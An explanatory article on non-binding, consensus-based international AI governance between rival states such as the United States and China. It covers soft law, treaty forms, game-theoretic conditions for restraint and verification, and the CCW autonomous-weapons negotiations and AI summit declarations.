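# Non-binding and sovereignty-respecting international AI governance among rival states

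## What non-binding, consensus-based and non-interfering mean

International AI governance is the texts, meetings and organisations through which states try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence across borders. Unlike in national AI law, no parliament, court or police force has authority over the states involved. So far it consists mostly of declarations, recommendations and principles, which governments adopt by general agreement and can choose whether to carry out.

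An AI system can cause harm outside the country where it was built. A company may train a system that attacks computer networks abroad or helps someone on another continent make a pathogen, and the government whose people are harmed has no authority over the company. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time, comes mainly from the United States and China. They are rival states in that they compete for security and technological advantage, and each expects the other to exploit any restraint. Neither accepts a common authority over its laboratories, so any rule they share has to be one that both have agreed to, and each will want some way of knowing whether the other keeps it.

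In this kind of cooperation, "non-binding" refers to the legal force of a promise, "consensus-based" to how a group of states adopts it, and "non-interfering" to what outsiders may do inside a state's borders. Compliance with a voluntary text can still be checked, though it is easy to confuse the terms and assume otherwise.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes how law-like international rules are along three dimensions, each of which is a matter of degree and can vary independently. Obligation is how far a commitment legally binds a state, so that others can judge its conduct by the rules and procedures of international law. Precision is how unambiguously a rule defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how far states have authorised third parties, such as courts or international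 organisations, to interpret and apply the rule.

The Recommendation on AI of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, is near the low end of obligation. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, describe it as a political commitment by the adhering governments to make their best efforts, with no legal force. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024, combines high obligation with low precision. It is a treaty, so it binds any state that ratifies it, but its wording is loose. For instance, parties must address the risks of AI in the private sector in a manner that fits the convention's purpose, but each chooses its own means. The European Union's AI Act is at the high end of delegation. Golpayegani and colleagues explain that it binds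 companies as well as governments, and that individuals can rely on it directly in national courts. But it is a poor model for Washington and Beijing, because the EU's members had already handed over a good deal of authority to the union.

Precision matters more in international agreements than in domestic law. Domestic courts can define a vague standard such as "due care" case by case. Abbott and colleagues point out that states usually interpret for themselves the vague international norms meant to govern them, and that some treaty provisions are too general for anyone to meaningfully assess compliance. A promise to promote "trustworthy AI" has this weakness, because two governments could both claim to honour it while one deploys a system that the other considers reckless. A precise rule is not always stricter, though. In their example, drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour may slow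 down more for a sign that reads "drive slowly" than for a limit of 55.

Abbott and colleagues deliberately exclude both compliance and the content of the rule from their definition. A declaration with no legal force could have the same substance as a treaty, and whether states comply more with the treaty is an empirical question.

### Four kinds of text

A non-binding commitment, also known as soft law, is a written undertaking between states that creates expectations but no duty under international law. Whether a commitment is binding depends on the intent of the states that adopt it. Lawyers presume that a significant agreement between states is legally binding unless the parties indicate otherwise, so governments that want soft law have to signal it through wording or form. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, did so in 2021 by issuing its text on the ethics of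 AI as a "recommendation" for member states to apply voluntarily.

Some legally non-binding commitments are politically binding, meaning that states have declared they will carry them out. Breaking them has political consequences, such as protest or retaliation in kind, but no legal ones. The classic example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states, from both sides of the Cold War and some neutrals, agreed on principles for borders, human rights and military contacts. They declared their determination to act on it, but specified that it was not eligible for registration with the United Nations as a treaty. The category has no sharp border. For example, the promise of best efforts in the OECD text is a stronger commitment than advice but a weaker one than the Helsinki declaration.

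A treaty may also be legally binding but impose few specific obligations. One example is the Council of Europe convention, which is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and by September 2026 only the European Union had deposited one, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The article draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is hard law in form but so far mostly a signal. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, even before ratifying it. If the convention enters into force, a Conference of the Parties will interpret it and follow its implementation,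 but this body is not a court and cannot impose sanctions.

The remaining type is the most likely to mislead, because the treaty is binding but the rules on AI may not be. A founding treaty can oblige states to pay dues and follow procedures while the organisation it creates issues only advice. The UN Charter, for example, is a treaty, but the General Assembly has no formal power to legislate. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whose founding agreement 29 states signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, may be the newest example. According to the international lawyer Magliveras (2026), its members would have to pay annual contributions and give at least a year's notice before leaving. Its functions include aligning development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, building policy consensus and sharing best practices. None of the functions he lists is a power to impose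 rules on members, although he thinks the organisation might one day produce legally binding principles. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported in November that China was the first founding member to approve it.

When a state breaks a binding rule, an injured state can bring a legal claim and demand reparation and, if that fails, take proportionate countermeasures. After a breach of a soft commitment, it can complain, argue and apply political pressure. This difference is real but narrower than in domestic law, because no central authority enforces either kind of commitment. Binding treaties may also allow withdrawal. Most arms control agreements let a party leave if, in its own judgment, "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. Abbott and colleagues leave open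 whether legal form changes conduct much where no court or agency has strong authority, but they observe that states take great care over how they frame their agreements, which suggests that governments believe it does.

### Consensus

Under consensus, a text is adopted when no participating state formally objects. Strict unanimity requires every state to vote in favour, while majority voting allows some states to outvote the rest. Suppose twenty-nine of thirty states support a declaration on AI testing and one has doubts. If that state stays silent, the declaration passes by consensus but fails under strict unanimity. If it objects, the declaration fails under both rules and could pass only by majority vote.

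Consensus gives every state a veto, but a state has to use it openly and against all the others. Governments often prefer to let a text pass and record how they interpret it or which paragraph they do not accept. Adoption by consensus is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds.

The forum post *Lit review of some international organisations* compares the main voting rules. It associates unanimity with smaller and security-related organisations, where states are more willing to join because the risk of exploitation is low, and where compliance is high but decisions are slow. Majority voting, used in most UN agencies, is faster but deters states that expect to lose. Weighted voting, used in development banks, attracts powerful states but is associated with lower compliance. The link between unanimity and compliance calls for caution. States may comply with a text that any member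 can block simply because it requires little that they were not already doing.

Organisations can also combine consensus with voting. According to Magliveras, WAICO's Council is to seek consensus first and, if every effort to reach it fails, decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting.

Whether a text is adopted by consensus does not determine whether it is legally binding. The Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that negotiates by consensus, produced the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is a binding treaty. The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority vote that create no legal duty, such as its 2024 resolution on AI in the military domain.

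### Non-interference in law and in diplomacy

Sovereignty is a state's supreme authority within its own territory and its independence from outside authority. Non-interference is the principle that states stay out of one another's domestic affairs. The legal principle is fairly narrow, but diplomats often use the term much more broadly.

Article 2(7) of the UN Charter bars the United Nations from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", with an exception for enforcement measures by the Security Council. The article restrains only the UN itself. States' duty not to intervene in one another's affairs comes from customary law, the rules that arise from what states do in the belief that the law requires it. The leading account of that duty is the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*.

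Nicaragua had complained of American support for the contras, rebels fighting its government. Under the court's two-part test, an unlawful intervention must bear on a matter each state may decide freely, such as its political system, economic system or foreign policy, and must use coercion to sway that choice. Arming, training and financing the contras met the test. The United States had also stopped economic aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 per cent and imposed a trade embargo, but the court declined to treat these measures as a breach of the principle.

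This permits much of what rival states might do about each other's AI. A government does not coerce another by criticising its AI law, publishing evidence that a foreign model is unsafe or asking for access to a data centre. Refusing to sell advanced chips would probably not be coercion either, on the court's reasoning about the embargo, although it might still breach trade law. Lawyers disagree about where coercion begins, especially for covert cyber operations, but a state that sabotaged a rival's data centre would find it much harder to argue that it had not used coercion.

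The diplomatic principle of non-interference has no such threshold. The Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which China and India wrote into a 1954 agreement on Tibet, include "mutual non-interference in each other's internal affairs" and do not mention coercion. Under that wording, public criticism or persistent demands for information can count as interference. A 1981 UN General Assembly declaration set out a similarly broad reading, which required states to avoid hostile propaganda, among other things. Most Western states voted against it, so the broad version has never been generally accepted as law, but it remains the working assumption of several regional bodies. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* presents a version of an AI text from that organisation, a security and economic bloc that includes China, Russia and India. The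 text bases a planned dialogue mechanism on "respecting national sovereignty". Any member could invoke this phrase against a proposal for outside scrutiny, although it prohibits nothing specific.

### Inspection by consent

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state does what it promised. Much of it is done remotely, for example by satellite. Inspection is verification that requires access, with outsiders entering a site, examining a machine or reading records inside the state concerned.

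An inspection to which a state has consented is not unlawful interference. Consent is a defence to what would otherwise be a breach of international law, but that defence is hardly needed here, because unlawful intervention requires coercion and inspectors who come by agreement coerce no one. Nor does a state lose its sovereignty by agreeing. In the *Wimbledon* case of 1923, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, held that the capacity to enter into international engagements is an attribute of sovereignty. In the Nicaragua judgment, the later court said that a state may bind itself even on how it holds elections, though it found that Nicaragua had made only a political pledge on that subject. Consent covers only what the state agreed to, and a treaty that one state extracts from another by the threat of force is void.

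Still, no rule obliges a government to agree to an inspection. It may fear that inspectors will copy a model or learn the layout of a military data centre, or that one visit will set a precedent for others, and so refuse in the name of sovereignty. Refusing may be a sound political judgement, but the law of non-intervention does not require it.

Legal force, consensus and openness to inspection are therefore separate properties, and states have combined the first and last of them in every possible way:

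| | Inspection | No inspection |
|---|---|---|
| **Legally binding** | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) |
| **Not legally binding** | Stockholm Document (1986) | UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) |

Negotiators worked by consensus on all four, so consensus did not by itself keep inspectors out. Washington and Moscow both accepted the three older texts. The most surprising is the Stockholm Document, a politically binding agreement on military exercises in Europe. Cold War adversaries let each other's inspectors in under it, although no treaty required them to. No AI text has yet opened a frontier laboratory in the United States or China to a rival's inspectors. Proposals to do so have to overcome the laboratories' secrecy and the two governments' distrust of each other, and a treaty would remove neither.

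## When states keep a promise that no court enforces

No court can make the United States or China keep a promise about AI, whether the promise is a treaty or a declaration. Each government will keep it only as long as doing so serves its interests better than breaking it. Whether it does depends mostly on the problem the promise addresses. In a coordination problem, such as agreeing on a shared vocabulary, each state gains by doing what the other does. A restraint problem, such as limiting a capability, is harder because each state gains by cheating while the other complies.

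### Coordination and restraint

Suppose states A and B want to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents and must choose between two warning formats, X and Y. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses X** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If two states prefer different formats for warnings, they may argue for months over which to use. But once they have settled on one, neither gains by switching, because a warning that the other side cannot read is useless. A clear statement of which format to use is therefore enough, even without a court to enforce it.

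Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, call such an agreed solution a focal point. One of their examples is the Olympic Games. Several countries may want to host them, but once the International Olympic Committee picks a city, the other countries do not stage rival games. Another is the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, under which 27 members harmonise how they inspect ships for pollution and safety. A treaty would also work, but soft law is often easier because lower-ranking officials who know the subject can conclude it themselves.

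Now suppose the two governments promise not to train AI systems above a certain size.

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If state B complies, state A gets 5 by cheating and 3 by complying. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and nothing by complying. So A does better by cheating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 1, although both could have had 3 by complying. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Clearer wording in the agreement would not help, because neither side has misunderstood anything.

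In *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991), the political scientist Charles Lipson points out that states can behave in an orderly way simply because each is doing what suits it best. He reserves the word "cooperation" for situations that also involve "the possibilities of betrayal and regret".

Many promises about AI combine a coordination problem with a prisoner's dilemma. Two governments may both want a common definition of a frontier model, until they notice that one version would require only one of them to report its systems. A warning line needs a common format, but a government that uses it to report its own accident also reveals a weakness. Guzman and Meyer add that states cannot always observe each other's payoffs, so they may want a treaty in case an apparent coordination problem turns out to be a prisoner's dilemma.

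### How much detection restraint needs

The second table describes a single encounter. Rival states deal with each other year after year, so a government that cheats today may lose the benefits of restraint later. How much this deters it depends on five quantities:

- R is the payoff per round from mutual restraint.
- P is the payoff per round after the agreement has broken down.
- T is the payoff per round from cheating undetected.
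- d is the weight a state puts on the next round. At d = 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 9 now.
- q is the chance per round that the other side detects a cheat.

In this model, T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. A state that cheats receives T in every round up to and including the one in which its rival discovers the cheating, and cooperation then ends for good.

A state that always complies gets R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). A state that cheats gets T now. With probability 1 − q nobody notices, and it faces the same situation in the next round. With probability q the rival finds out, and the cheater gets P in every later round, worth P/(1 − d) in total. If V is the value of cheating, then

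V = T + d[(1 − q)V + qP/(1 − d)]

Solving for V gives

V = [T + dqP/(1 − d)] / [1 − d(1 − q)]

Restraint holds if R/(1 − d) is at least as large as V. Rearranged, the condition is

**q ≥ (T − R)(1 − d) / (d(R − P))**

The required chance of detection rises with the extra gain from cheating, T − R, and falls with the loss from a breakdown, R − P. It also falls as states care more about the future. The same threshold applies to a state that plans to cheat for one round and then comply again.

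With R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, the results are:

| Payoff from cheating (T) | Required chance of detection per round (q) |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 0.11 |
| 15 | about 0.67 |
| 21 | 1 |
| 25 | none suffices |

When the temptation to cheat (T) is small, fairly crude monitoring is enough. At T = 5, the rival needs only a one-in-nine chance of catching a cheat each round. At T = 15 it needs a two-in-three chance, and above T = 21 even certain detection fails to deter cheating, because a single round of it is worth more than all the future benefits of restraint. In *Information and International Agreements*, a study of how nearly 200 treaties handle information, Raustiala (2010) writes that a lack of information about performance is often a major barrier to cooperation.

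Detection deters cheating only if the other side responds to it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that transparency matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes. The q in the formula is therefore the chance that a rival both catches a violation and acts on it. If intelligence agencies would catch 20 per cent of violations but their government would respond to only half of those, q is 0.10, which is slightly too low to deter cheating even when T = 5.

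Meeting the condition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because cheating is still the best reply for a state that expects the other to cheat. When detection is good enough, the two states therefore face something closer to a coordination problem, in which each would rather show restraint if the other does. A non-binding declaration can help by making clear what each expects of the other, but it can do much less when q is too low.

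### Where AI strains the assumptions

The most doubtful assumption for AI is that a breakdown puts both states back at P. Suppose a government secretly trains a more capable system, uses it to speed up its own research and is still ahead when its rival finds out. Its payoff after the breakdown is higher than 1. If that payoff is 2, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating at T = 5 doubles to about 0.22. If it is 3 or more, the cheater does at least as well after the breakdown as it did under restraint, so no probability of detection, however high, can deter it.

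Nobody knows whether a lead in AI could be decisive, but restraint can fail even so, if one government fears that the other believes it could be. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and that the incentives to sign an agreement may depend sensitively on this gap. With a gap that small, a few months of undetected work could matter a great deal.

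Rapid technical change is a related difficulty. A round is roughly the time between chances to catch a cheat. If a rival can check only once a year and the technology changes a lot in that time, both states may put little weight on the next round. At d = 0.5, even with T = 5, the promise holds only if cheating is certain to be caught.

The formula also leaves out false alarms. Suppose a compliant state faces a 5 per cent chance in each round that its rival wrongly accuses it and ends the agreement. Restraint is then worth less, because a state can lose its benefits without cheating. At T = 5, the chance of catching a real cheat must rise from 0.11 to about 0.21 to sustain the agreement. At T = 15, even certain detection is not quite enough. Monitoring that raises many suspicions but settles few of them could therefore make an agreement less stable.

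Permanent breakdown, which game theorists call the "grim strategy", is also an extreme threat. Two governments that both lose from a collapse have good reason to repair the agreement, and a state that expects forgiveness has less to fear from being caught breaking it.

Some of the differences could make restraint easier. If both governments believe that an unrestrained race could end in catastrophe, P is much lower than 1. At P = −5, the chance of detection required for T = 15 falls from 0.67 to about 0.17. Finke similarly argues that states accepted nuclear inspections they might otherwise have considered too expensive or an affront to their sovereignty because they thought nuclear war an unacceptable risk. Washington's and Beijing's beliefs about the dangers of AI may therefore matter as much as their ability to monitor each other.

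### What legal form can change

The formula does not include legal form, so if a treaty and a declaration contain the same promise and all five quantities are the same, restraint is equally stable under both. Guzman and Meyer make a similar point about reciprocity, the threat to stop complying if the other side stops, which they say works just as well for soft law as for a treaty. A treaty can make restraint more stable only by changing one of the quantities or by exposing states to a loss that the formula leaves out.

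The most obvious such cost is to a state's reputation. Guzman and Meyer argue that a treaty is the most solemn promise a state can make, so a state that breaks one loses more credibility and gets less in return for its promises afterwards. Suppose that a cheater suffers a one-off loss of C on discovery, in addition to the breakdown. The condition becomes

q ≥ (T − R)(1 − d) / (d[(R − P) + (1 − d)C])

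With C = 10, the required chance of detection, q, falls from 0.67 to about 0.44 at T = 15. Restraint also becomes possible at T = 25, but only if q is at least about 0.81. Breaking a political commitment also damages a state's reputation, however, so the benefit of a treaty is only the difference between that loss and the loss from breaking the treaty.

For rivals, this difference may be small. Lipson observes that a state with a poor reputation for keeping promises risks little by staking that reputation on another promise. Guzman and Meyer note that scholars disagree over whether a state has one reputation or several, for different partners and subjects, and whether a reputation belongs to the state or to its current government. If China already expects American administrations to abandon their predecessors' agreements, an American president has less credibility to lose with Beijing by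 abandoning one.

Ratification could also help a state judge whether its rival intends to cooperate. In *The Dilemma of Informal Governance*, Verdier considers a state that benefits from cooperating in any case but unknowingly makes an informal deal with one that always prefers to cheat. The first state risks exploitation for as long as the deal lasts. A formal agreement would let its partner prove its good faith by taking on the burden of negotiation and ratification, but much of the appeal of an informal deal is that it avoids this burden. Verdier argues that informal deals can still last when the dilemma is mild and the partners have outside options. The United States and China have few such options for frontier AI, since neither can replace the other with a different partner.

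Senate approval of a treaty would be a stronger signal of American resolve than a vote by China's legislature would be of Chinese resolve. An American treaty in the strict sense needs two-thirds of the Senate, which is hard to get. Presidents can avoid this by seeking simple majorities in both houses of Congress, and sometimes they can conclude a binding agreement without any vote. Guzman and Meyer add that authoritarian governments are unlikely to have a legislature that restrains them abroad.

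An outside inspector would change the calculation more directly, by raising q. Inspection does not require a treaty, as the Stockholm Document showed, although a treaty may make it easier to give inspectors detailed powers. An inspector could also make cheating more damaging to a state's reputation. Guzman and Meyer point out that other states often cannot see what happened, and that the injured state cannot credibly show its partner was at fault without a disinterested adjudicator. If China accused the United States of exceeding a limit on training, and Washington denied it, most governments could not independently tell whom to believe. A trusted inspector could settle the dispute, including by clearing a state that had done nothing wrong.

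### Why governments choose the weaker form

States often avoid treaties, even though treaties may make their promises more credible. Lipson gives four reasons: they want to avoid a formal and visible pledge, avoid ratification, be able to change the terms later, or reach an agreement quickly. Some informal agreements concern major matters, such as the one that ended the Cuban missile crisis.

Each of these advantages has a drawback. An agreement that a government can easily change is also easy to abandon. Skipping the ratification debate hides how much domestic support the agreement has and loses a chance to mobilise the officials and private groups who might later defend it. An AI deal that two leaders reach quickly and quietly may have few defenders when one of them leaves office.

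Guzman and Meyer doubt that ratification explains much, because most governments, unlike the American one, face no serious legislative check. Their alternative explanation starts from the harm done by broken promises. A party that breaks a domestic contract pays damages to the other party. When a state breaks a treaty, its reputation suffers, but the injured state gains nothing from that. A heavier reputational penalty therefore prevents some violations but increases the two states' combined loss from the rest.

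Suppose two states consider a hundred ways the future might turn out. In seventy, both would comply with either a treaty or a non-binding agreement (soft law). In ten, only a treaty would keep them both compliant, and each violation it prevents leaves them better off by a combined 4, for a total gain of 40. In the other twenty, one of them would break even a treaty, and the treaty's heavier penalty leaves them worse off by a combined 3 each time, for a total loss of 60. They would therefore be better off with soft law. On this account, states might choose soft law because they expect circumstances in which no penalty would be enough to secure compliance, which plausibly describes two rivals agreeing on AI.

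Guzman and Meyer also see soft law as a way of updating rules. States that expect a rule to become outdated may want a leading state to be able to depart from it openly and see whether the others follow. They cite the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member states coordinate their nuclear exports. The group's guidelines had ruled out civilian nuclear trade with India, but the United States negotiated a deal with India anyway, and in 2008 the group accepted it.

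This arrangement seems well suited to fast-changing technology, since a limit on compute (the chips and data centres behind AI) could be obsolete within a few years. But it depends on one state, or a small group of like-minded states, taking the lead. Guzman and Meyer warn that cooperation can break down if several states each adopt the rule they prefer. Washington and Beijing could each announce its own reading of an AI commitment, and neither would have much reason to follow the other's.

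These accounts treat informality as a sensible answer to a problem between states. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, questions that approach and focuses on officials in powerful states, who may favour informal bodies because such bodies protect the officials' own autonomy. Evidence for any of these explanations was thin for a long time. Koremenos (2011) still knew of no systematic test of Lipson's claims about when cooperation is best left informal. Lipson's four reasons are therefore a good list of motives, but they do not show that governments choose the form that works best.

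### High compliance with shallow promises

States keep most of their international agreements, and some scholars infer from this that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues call this view the "managerial" school, and its best-known representatives are Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. *On Compliance*, the Chayeses' 1993 article (included in Simmons and Steinberg's 2007 *International Law and International Relations*), argues that states often fall short without deliberately cheating. For example, the text may be ambiguous, or the state may be unable to do what it promised. In such cases, consultation, technical help and more openness will do more good than punishment.

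Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but think it proves much less than it seems to, because states may choose promises that are easy to keep. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals are down by 75 per cent, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have chosen easier music.

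The board member failed to control for difficulty. Downs and colleagues measure an agreement's difficulty by its depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. If two governments promise not to train any AI system more than ten times larger than the biggest either has planned, both will probably comply. But the promise has no depth, so their compliance is no evidence that they would accept a real limit.

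Deeper agreements also need stronger enforcement. Downs and colleagues show this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and have a discount factor of 0.95. The threat of two rounds of punishment can sustain a 5 per cent cut. Even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as cuts deepen.

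The United States and the Soviet Union largely observed the SALT II arms control treaty, although the United States never ratified it. Lipson treats this as a tacit agreement between adversaries. It is a less encouraging precedent than it looks, because the two sides had agreed to limits that fitted the programmes they already planned. Downs and colleagues point out that the treaty left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. In trade, by contrast, deeper commitments came with stronger penalties for breaking them.

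Downs and colleagues admit exceptions to their argument. The START treaty cut the strategic nuclear delivery vehicles it covered by about 30 per cent and warheads by 40 per cent, without any special provision for punishment. Downs and colleagues suspect that the treaty required less change than it appears to, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and would probably have made cuts anyway. That is reasonable, but it shows how much their argument depends on guesses about what states would otherwise have done. The Chayeses hold that no empirical method can establish the general level of compliance. Neither side can therefore settle the dispute by counting kept promises. For AI, the more useful evidence is whether a government gave up something it had planned to do.

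### Leaving openly instead of cheating

A government may sign an agreement in good faith and later change its mind. Finke expects this to happen faster with AI than in most fields, because views of AI's risks and benefits are likely to change quickly. He considers an agreement between the NATO countries and China to cap the compute used to train an AI system. No signatory can shut down another's development, so each state's main reason to comply is to protect its reputation. He argues that states are more likely to violate such an agreement if it preserves too little of their sovereignty, because a state with no acceptable way out may cheat.

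The basic model does not support this, because a government that now prefers a breakdown gets P if it leaves openly but can get T for a while by cheating first. Legal withdrawal becomes more attractive only if cheating brings an additional loss that withdrawal avoids, such as the reputational loss C. That loss may also be unreliable. Finke notes that reputation is worth most if states with and without advanced AI keep gaining from trade with each other, which is uncertain.

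Exit clauses can cause trouble. The United States used one in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many parties still do not recognise that withdrawal. Finke includes a withdrawal clause mainly because an outsider might catch up, and he would leave it out if every state capable of developing frontier AI had signed. This fits poorly with his warning about sovereignty, since a signatory could change its mind about AI even if no outsider were catching up.

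An agreement with a fixed end date creates a different problem. If both sides know which round is the last, neither can deter cheating in that round by threatening to end future cooperation. Each then expects the other to cheat at the end, which weakens the incentive to comply in the round before, and so on back to the first. Finke worries that AI developers who expect the cap to lapse will use the remaining time to prepare for a rapid expansion. He still recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

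Finke recommends that a state wanting to leave early because of extraordinary events give four months' notice. He imagines a non-signatory that has acquired enough chips to match the leading states and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre to date took about four months to build, so a signatory that gave notice at once would be free of the cap by the time its new competitor was ready. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study he cites, and START required six.

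A short notice period suits a state that wants to leave but gives its rivals less time to respond. With a non-binding commitment, rivals may get no warning at all, because a government can renounce it overnight unless the text requires notice. Negotiators can include such a requirement. It would not be legally enforceable, but a government that left without notice would break a second, much more visible promise.

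## What global consensus on AI has produced

At the AI summits held since 2023, a government that dislikes the final text can decline to endorse it, and the others go ahead. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, one objection blocks the text for everyone, so these talks show more clearly how consensus affects wording. Their drafts are also public, whereas governments negotiate summit declarations mostly in private.

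### From first draft to adoption

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026 its parties, now 128, discussed weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention in a Group of Governmental Experts. The group's task was to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the agenda in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one session. An instrument could be a treaty or a voluntary code, so governments that wanted opposite results could all accept the mandate.

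Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, compiled a first "rolling text" from the states' proposals in 2024 and kept revising it. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has one passage in square brackets, which usually mark wording that negotiators have not settled. The passage would limit the definition of an autonomous weapon to this convention, making the definition harder to cite elsewhere. In den Bosch later described the agreed definition as "within the framework of the CCW", so the limit seems to have survived in some form.

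The draft opens by stating that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a government can concede a paragraph early and take the concession back if it dislikes a later one. This makes compromises safer to offer, but it gives a lot of power to any government still objecting at the end of the negotiations.

Two campaign groups quoted older versions in their comments: Article 36 (2024), again in Article 36 (2025), and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026). Their quotations can be set against the December draft:

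| | Older draft | December 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Which weapons count | Those that "identify and/or select, and engage a target" (early 2025) | Those that "identify, select, and engage a target" |
| What humans contribute | "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement" (July 2024) | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
| What the weapon's effects must be for those responsible | "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" | "adequately anticipated and controlled" |

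The first change could narrow the definition. Under "and/or", a weapon that selected its own target from a list drawn up by humans might count, whereas the December wording requires a weapon to perform all three functions. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, a newsletter on the talks, explains that the chair had restored "identify" and, for states that feared this narrowing, added a sentence clarifying that a weapon still counts if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets.

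The second change made the text stronger, because "involvement" could mean little more than switching the weapon on. The third weakened it, because a commander may be able to anticipate roughly what a weapon will do even if nobody can later reconstruct why it struck a particular building. Human Rights Watch asked the group to restore the older wording.

In the final week, the group argued over whether to change "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". In the older phrase "human" covers both nouns, but in the newer one the control could come from software or from a limit on where the weapon operates. According to the United Nations transcript, Israel welcomed the change because the older phrase was easily read as meaning ongoing human control over the weapon. Greece preferred the older phrase but could accept the new one because, in its view, the text still made clear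 that humans exercise the control. The two governments accepted the same words for nearly opposite reasons. Canada and Panama also said they could accept wording that was not their first choice.

Some objections were practical. One proposal would have required a human to remain able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this would be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds.

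A few hours before adoption, Türkiye read its own interpretation into the record. It said that "must" in the text only reflects duties each state already has, that "control and human judgement" sets no new legal standard, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a treaty. The chair agreed to record the statement. According to a further United Nations transcript, he had just recorded his own understanding that the definition depends on what a weapon "is capable of". The group had considered definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. Under such a definition, a government could have exempted a weapon by declaring a different purpose for it.

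The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. The following week, at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia welcomed the report and said its position had not changed. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and said each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control.

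Downs and colleagues would call this a shallow agreement, since Russia and Türkiye both made clear that they did not intend to change anything because of it. Still, after arguing for a decade about how to define an autonomous weapon, states now have a common definition, which any later rule would need. In the previous section's terms, the group solved part of a coordination problem but did not address the restraint problem.

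### Four summit declarations

The general AI summits have no veto of this kind. The host government negotiates a text with the countries it invited, then publishes a list of those that endorse it.

| Text | Who endorsed it | Most specific thing it asks of governments |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Build a shared understanding of frontier AI risks and develop policies based on them, such as tools for safety testing |
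| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Work out the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe |
| Paris Statement, February 2025 | About 60 states and organisations, including China but not the United States or the United Kingdom | Cooperate on access to AI, its effects on jobs and its energy use |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 states and organisations, including the United States and China | Share tools and resources through voluntary platforms |

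The Bletchley Declaration, from a summit at Bletchley Park in England, describes the danger of AI more clearly than what governments should do about it. It warns that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether intentional or not. But it also accepts that national approaches may differ, so a government could endorse it without changing any policy.

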